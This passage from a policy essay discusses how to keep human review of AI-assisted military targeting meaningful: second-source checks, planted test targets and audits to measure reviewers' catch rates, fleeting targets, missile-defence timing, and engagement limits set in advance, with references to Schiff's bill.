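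Two people who consult the same outdated database will probably make the same mistake. Gbele, citing the New York Times, writes that when target information from the Defense Intelligence Agency is out of date, officers are supposed to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's data before a strike. The US process therefore already called for a second source before Minab, at least in principle. To be more than a formality, the second check should require new evidence, such as a recent image or a search for the site in local directories, and the system should block the attack until someone has recorded the result.

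If a senior officer who wants the target struck settles every dispute between reviewers, the second check will catch few errors. If either reviewer can veto an attack, the force will pass up more valid targets. That loss is reasonable when the target is a house full of people but could be too great when it is an artillery battery firing on troops.

### Measuring the catch rate

Reviewers could still miss most errors with all of these measures in place. The most direct way to find out how many they miss is to plant false targets among the real recommendations, as airports do with images of weapons. If reviewers reject 80 of 100 planted targets, they probably catch between 71% and 87% of errors of that kind.

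At 1,000 recommendations a day, making one in every hundred a planted test file would yield 100 tests in ten days and take about 1% of the reviewers' time. Twenty reviewers would see only five each, enough to assess the team but not any individual. The system would need to block the test files from reaching a firing unit. If the headquarters couldn't guarantee that, it could run the test on a separate copy of the system.

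A planted file on a former barracks that became a school, with the old label and imagery still in place, would test reviewers much better than one that labelled a hospital as a tank factory. The hospital file would show only whether reviewers were paying any attention. Planted files can't measure errors that nobody has thought of, so a force also needs audits to measure those.

An auditor would take a random sample of recommendations, including ones that reviewers rejected, and investigate each thoroughly to estimate how many were wrong. Comparing that error rate with the override rate gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

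highest possible catch rate = override rate / error rate

If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. Comparing the two rates can therefore reveal that reviewers are approving recommendations with little scrutiny, but to establish that they review well, an auditor also has to check whether the recommendations they rejected were wrong.

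Ten analysts would need about 19 working days to investigate 300 recommendations for five hours each. That is feasible, though some cases would remain unresolved. Auditors may also share the assumptions of the people they check, so CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for records that allow independent review, not only internal record-keeping. Schiff's bill would require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions. If these included the time spent on each file and the evidence opened, auditors could also identify skipped checks.

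Planted targets and audits would show a force whether its caps, minimum times and second checks were working, which it could only guess without knowing its catch rate. They don't protect anyone directly, and an audit usually comes after the strike.

### Fleeting targets and an enemy that does not wait

Commanders have serious objections to these proposals. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for only a few minutes and can fire again if it escapes.

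This objection applies only to targets that move or change. Even for a launcher, staff can do much of the work early by establishing what this type of launcher looks like, which civilian vehicles resemble it and where civilians live. The reviewer then has a narrower question to answer in the final minute. A force could measure how serious the problem is by recording how many targets escaped during review and what they did next.

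In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula doubts that a targeting process designed for counter-insurgency would suit a war with China, where the pace and scale of operations would be very different. ARI itself accepts that too long a delay could give an advantage to an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) also calls the case for AI-enabled autonomy serious, since AI can process information faster than any human team.

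Deptula may well be right that a force could not spend days on each target in such a war. But striking wrong targets also wastes weapons. If 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong and a ten-minute check of each target catches half of the errors, the checks take about 167 staff hours and save 50 strikes for real targets. A force that is short of missiles therefore has a military reason to make those checks, apart from the law. The argument is weaker if the headquarters is under attack and reviewers are dead or cut off from their data.

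A person may not have time to approve each shot at incoming missiles. A missile travelling one kilometre a second and detected 30 kilometres away will arrive in 30 seconds. If ten arrive together, one person has three seconds for each, including the time the interceptor needs to reach it. Defences on armoured vehicles have to stop rockets within milliseconds, so a rule requiring a person to approve each shot would leave the crew undefended.

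### Limits set in advance

When there is no time to judge each shot, people can decide beforehand what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. A captain might allow a ship's defensive system to fire for the next four hours at objects within 20 kilometres that approach faster than any airliner flies. The captain can spend an hour on that decision, check it against civilian flight routes and switch the system off if conditions change.

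Schiff's bill would similarly require the weapons it covers to complete engagements within a designated time and area and against a designated set of targets, and to stop if they could not. The bill distinguishes a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, from a general type, such as every tank of one model. Under the bill, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups that a person has already selected.

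This approach works best when sensors can measure what makes something a target, such as speed and direction, and when few civilian objects share those features. It works badly when the targets are people. An approval to strike "men in this district with a score above 80, for the next month" specifies a place, a duration and a type of target, but it would authorize thousands of deaths without anyone checking any identification. The limits can also be wrong, as when the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado used criteria broad enough to include a friendly aircraft on its way home.

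The limits therefore need their own review. Before authorising the system, the captain's staff could run the proposed criteria against a month of recorded air traffic and count the civilian and friendly aircraft that would have met them. If they found any, they could narrow the criteria and repeat the test.
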